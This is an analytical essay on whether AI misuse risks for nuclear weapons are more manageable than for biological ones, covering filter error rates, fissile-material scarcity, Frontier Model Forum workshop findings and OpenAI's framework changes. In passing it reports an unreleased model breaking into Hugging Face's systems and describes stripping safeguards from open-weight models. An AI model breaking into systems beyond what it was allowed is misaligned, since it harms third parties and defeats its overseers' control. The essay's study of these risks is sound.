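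In biology, the difficulty is deciding which borderline documents to remove. O'Brien and colleagues also made a version of their filter with a far more lenient threshold, which removed 0.94% of the documents in the main training phase, compared with 8.42% for the strict version. A developer's choice between the two thresholds determines whether a model learns from about 31 million documents. No comparable public count exists for nuclear text. A law could name an official to rule on disputed documents, but the official would still have to judge millions of pages that are useful for medicine and might also be useful for a weapon.

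## Whether scarce material matters more than secrecy

A chatbot cannot supply fissile material, which governments keep under armed guard. Nuclear misuse of AI may therefore look more manageable than biological misuse because the material is scarce, regardless of how the law restricts information. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, Case Lackner and Kara (2025) think that a modern weapon is probably beyond any group other than a state, but that such a group might manage a crude device using public information. They see access to material as the main bottleneck. If they are right, classification does less to make nuclear misuse manageable than the argument assumes.

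Secrecy and scarcity overlap as explanations because part of Restricted Data concerns the production of special nuclear material, and secrecy about enrichment helps keep that material scarce. A government that wants to make its own material has to overcome both obstacles, while a group that hopes to steal some has to get past guards and hardly needs to know the details of enrichment. The case for treating scarcity as a separate explanation is therefore stronger for terrorists than for states.

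### What a filter's success is worth

The scarcity of nuclear material affects how much a filter's misses matter, but not how many there are. The filter that Anthropic built with the NNSA caught 94.8% of harmful test prompts, and it would have missed the same 5.2% if plutonium were easy to obtain.

Let m be the chance that a person who has the right information also gets the material and completes the physical work. A perfect filter can reduce the person's chance of getting a usable answer by v − u, as before, so it can reduce the chance of a working weapon by only

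m × (v − u).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a usable answer to a dangerous request leads to a weapon one time in 10,000 for nuclear weapons and one time in 100 for biological ones, and that people can get such an answer only from the model. If a nuclear filter misses 20% of dangerous requests, the chance that a dangerous request leads to a weapon is one in 50,000. If a biological filter misses 5%, the chance is one in 2,000. The biological filter's miss rate is a quarter of the nuclear filter's, but the chance of a weapon is 25 times higher. A full comparison would also have to include the harm each weapon could do, which might widen or narrow the gap.

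A low m also lets a developer be more lenient, because an answer then adds less to the chance of a disaster. The developer can answer more borderline questions about reactors and annoy fewer engineers. In this respect scarcity makes nuclear filtering easier, and it would do so even if the government had classified nothing.

The scarcity of nuclear material makes it harder to tell whether a filter works. If the chance of a chatbot-assisted nuclear attack were one in 100,000 per year without any filter, a year without an attack would be almost equally likely whether or not the filter worked. A developer could easily credit the filter for the lack of attacks when the real reason was that the material was well guarded.

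Filtering still matters even though material is scarce. If a group did obtain enough material, missing information might be one of the few obstacles left, and a filter's mistakes would then matter a great deal. AI could also raise m, the chance of obtaining material, by helping people get past the guards.

### The obstacles in biology

Biology has no close counterpart to fissile material. Microbes reproduce, so a small sample can become a large one, and many dangerous pathogens occur in nature. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts the "inherent physical barriers" of the nuclear field with biosecurity and cybersecurity. Anthropic's observation about cheaper DNA synthesis and standardized kits also suggests that the physical barriers in biology are low and falling.

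Other evidence suggests that a lack of laboratory skill still holds attackers back. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI hypothesizes that learning laboratory work, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. If so, a person with a correct protocol may still fail repeatedly without knowing why.

OpenAI tried to measure how far Astra could supply that skill. Astra scored about 56% on 322 virology troubleshooting questions, while 36 experts had averaged 22%. It scored 48% on questions about unpublished laboratory procedures, where OpenAI's benchmark for a strong expert was about 36%. On questions about errors in published procedures, it scored 41%, below the benchmark of 54%.

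The result of the remaining test depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra correctly answered 38 of 60 questions on tacit knowledge, or 63%, which is below the experts' 80%. OpenAI also counts another 16 questions that Astra refused or only partly answered as successes, to avoid underestimating what the model knows, and this raises the score to 90%. The true figure could be anywhere between 63% and 90%.

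These are written tests, and a model that can explain why an experiment failed can't watch someone's technique while they repeat it. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as highly capable in biology, and it says that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion. The evidence therefore supports the view that a lack of skill still limits attackers, but less than it did when they had only textbooks.

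Even if skill were as great an obstacle to biological weapons today as fissile material is to nuclear weapons, a better AI model could teach more of the skill but couldn't supply the plutonium. A filter in biology therefore protects an obstacle that unfiltered models would tend to weaken, while a nuclear filter mostly adds to one that would remain without it.

### What the Frontier Model Forum found

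The Forum's research update of January 30, 2026 is about whether AI could weaken the protection of nuclear material and facilities. Experts at the Forum's workshops identified two worst outcomes: the theft of material in a form and quantity that someone might use in a weapon, and the sabotage of a facility, with severe harm to people and the environment.

How much AI adds to either danger depends on the defenses already in place. Operators use several independent layers of protection, so an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. They guard the most sensitive material most strictly. They try to prevent attacks and, if that fails, to detect and delay the intruders until help arrives. These defenses depend partly on keeping details of a site's security from attackers.

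The experts worried that AI might help attackers combine public data quickly, plan attacks, and deceive staff with convincing false messages. None of these abilities is specific to nuclear technology, and all could be used against other infrastructure. The Forum expects AI to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones.

Case Lackner and Kara, who report on the same project, say a few experts pointed out that software could sift through large amounts of data before the latest models existed, so it's unclear how much those models add. They also say attackers would probably still need physical access to the highest-risk facilities.

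The Frontier Model Forum sees three difficulties for AI developers:

- Much of the information about security measures and realistic threats is sensitive or classified. Without it, companies struggle to design tests or decide what level of risk should concern them.
- It can be harder than in biology or chemistry to identify specialized knowledge that is "harmful in isolation" from the wider threat to infrastructure.
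- Nobody has settled what additional protection AI makes necessary, or whether the AI industry or the nuclear industry should provide it.

The point about isolating harmful knowledge is the most damaging to the argument. A method for making a virus spread more easily is dangerous whoever the intended victims are, and a virologist can recognize it in a text. Someone trying to steal nuclear material mostly needs to know about buildings, alarms and people, and may ask about them without using any nuclear terms. A filter for nuclear content would miss those questions, and one broad enough to catch them would also flag questions from locksmiths, security managers and crime novelists.

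Much of the content that could help with theft and sabotage isn't nuclear, so the boundary around weapons information in the argument's second premise would not help. Here the boundary is clearer in biology than in the nuclear field, the reverse of the argument's comparison.

If material is the main obstacle, a terrorist group would need more help with stealing it than with designing a weapon, and a nuclear filter is least useful against theft. Even a perfect filter for weapon designs would withhold information that the group could use only after stealing the material.

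The finding is limited because it comes from preliminary discussions, not tests of filters, and because the workshops left out weapon design, where the NNSA's indicators evidently do separate most harmful prompts from harmless ones. The Forum also suggests that testing the security of facilities may be more appropriate than concentrating on what AI models can do, a conclusion that suits the AI companies it represents. Case Lackner and Kara likewise expect most of the burden to fall on the nuclear security community. The Forum funded their workshops, although they describe their research as independent.

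Their reasons are still good. Nuclear facilities differ widely and keep many details secret, so no developer could anticipate every way to misuse a model against them. Case Lackner and Kara still want developers to stop models from reconstructing non-public details, such as a facility's layout. The Forum mentions filters and tighter control over what the nuclear industry publishes as options.

### OpenAI's change of category

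OpenAI's decisions about nuclear risk show how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework (December 2023), OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats as a single category. In April 2025, it kept tracking biological and chemical capabilities but moved nuclear and radiological ones to its new research categories. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes tracked categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards."

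OpenAI gave both secrecy and physical barriers as reasons for the move. It acknowledged that basic information about weapon design is public, but said that building a working weapon takes much more information and expertise, which is classified. An attacker would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

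Secrecy affects the decision because it hinders both attackers and OpenAI's own research. OpenAI did not say whether secrecy or material mattered more. Its explanation points most clearly to measurability, one of the five criteria for tracking a risk. If a legal definition of nuclear secrets made safeguards easier to develop, nuclear weapons should have been among the first subjects with mature tests, but OpenAI had such tests for biology instead.

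OpenAI said it still protected against nuclear misuse after the move, building safeguards against dangerous requests about weapons and testing whether its models refused them. Within the new category, it prioritized nuclear risks over radiological ones because nuclear risks are likely to be much more severe.

The arrangement still seems to hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, repeats the reasons almost word for word. It says OpenAI "principally" builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. The framework sorts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities into three tiers of increasing risk, but it defines the upper two only for biological and chemical threats. In September, OpenAI reported its decisions on GPT-6 Astra under the three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI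 self-improvement.

OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) traces the decision to two cybersecurity events, neither related to nuclear weapons. Astra had come close to OpenAI's highest danger threshold for hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

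### Separating secrecy from material

Nuclear explosives are subject to a born-secret rule and also require scarce material, so studying them alone cannot show which of the two matters more. Other threats have different combinations of secrecy and scarcity.

| Threat | Does the born-secret rule apply? | Main physical obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives | Yes | Scarce and guarded fissile material |
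| Radiological weapons | Mostly not | Controls on radioactive sources, which many hospitals and industries use |
| Sabotage of nuclear facilities | Mostly not | Guards, barriers and safety systems |
| Chemical weapons | No | Controls on some substances, and the skill to make and handle them |
| Biological weapons | No | Laboratory skill, though experts disagree about how much |

Developers also differ in their access to official secrets, which allows a further comparison.

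#### Radiological weapons and sabotage

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The usual sources are byproduct material, which the definition of Restricted Data doesn't mention and which is much easier to find than plutonium. Radiological weapons therefore lack both of the nuclear field's supposed advantages, secrecy and scarce material. If they turned out to be harder to guard against than nuclear explosives, the lack of either could explain it, so they are a poor test of which matters more.

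OpenAI pays more attention to nuclear weapons, despite the greater obstacles to building one, because a nuclear explosion would do much more harm. A company's level of concern about a threat therefore isn't a good measure of how easy the threat would be to carry out.

Sabotage is a better test of whether secrecy makes nuclear risks manageable, because a saboteur needs no fissile material of their own and little or no Restricted Data, but has to get past substantial physical protection. If secrecy about weapons were what made nuclear risks manageable, sabotage should be among the hardest to manage. The Frontier Model Forum concluded instead that physical barriers and established security practices substantially reduce the risks AI poses to materials and facilities, which favors physical protection as the explanation.

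The Forum also found that harmful knowledge was hard to isolate. So the risk here seems fairly well controlled even though filtering seems difficult, as one would expect if the guards were the main protection.

The evidence moderately supports the view that physical obstacles matter more than the born-secret rule, but it can't show that secrecy of every kind is unimportant. Other legal categories protect security details at nuclear facilities, and defenses against sabotage rely partly on that protection. The evidence is also limited to expert judgment from one series of workshops.

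#### Chemical weapons

Chemistry has an official definition of controlled chemicals but no born-secret rule. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which nearly every country has accepted, lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients in three public schedules. Anthropic drew on Schedule 1 for its filter rules without needing a security clearance.

Some chemicals on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules have large industrial uses, and a toxic chemical that isn't listed still counts as a weapon under the treaty if someone intends to use it as one. A filter that looks for scheduled names can therefore catch harmless industrial text and miss unlisted weapons, and a filter that looks for pathogen names has the same problem.

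Comparing a chemical filter with a nuclear one could show whether secrecy makes filtering easier. If both were equally accurate on equally difficult prompts, a public definition would seem to be enough. Companies have published little that would allow this comparison, and Anthropic's results combine the fields. OpenAI builds safeguards against chemical threats but uses its biological tests to decide whether a model is dangerous in either field, because biological weapons could do more harm.

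For now, chemistry is a weak test of how well filters perform. It is stronger evidence that governments can give developers an authoritative list without making the underlying knowledge secret. Companies could improve the test by publishing separate error rates for each field.

#### Developers outside the United States

A developer outside the US generally lacks the US classification guides and the NNSA's risk indicators, but it can read virology papers and hire virologists. If access to US secrets improves a filter, that developer should be further behind US developers in nuclear filtering than in biological filtering.

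Let N₁ and B₁ be the detection rates of a company that works with the NNSA, for nuclear and biological prompts, and let N₂ and B₂ be the rates of a foreign company on the same prompts. The extra nuclear gap is

(N₁ − N₂) − (B₁ − B₂).

If the American company detected 95% of the nuclear prompts and 85% of the biology prompts, while the foreign company detected 80% of each, the American company's lead would be 15 percentage points in nuclear and 5 in biology, a difference of 10 points. Subtracting the biology gap allows for the possibility that one company is better at building filters in general. The comparison would also require both companies to flag harmless prompts at similar rates.

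Nobody appears to have published these figures. They would need careful interpretation anyway, because countries such as France and China have their own nuclear weapons, secrets and weapon designers, so a developer there might get help from its government. The fairest comparison would be with developers in countries that have never had a weapons program.

Open-weight models make the test harder still. Case Lackner and Kara warn that malicious users can easily disable the models' safeguards, and that some developers may never add adequate ones.

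Even American companies have published little about nuclear risks from these models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields. They did not attempt the same for nuclear weapons, so there is no worst-case nuclear result to compare with the biological one.

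The test is therefore well designed but has almost no data behind it. Foreign open-weight models do show that secrecy can help a developer who has no access to the secrets. If the US government has kept a weapon design off the internet, the design is missing from training data in every country, whether or not developers filter that data. Someone who downloads a model and removes its safeguards is then limited only by what the model doesn't know or can't work out, and by the guards around the fissile material.
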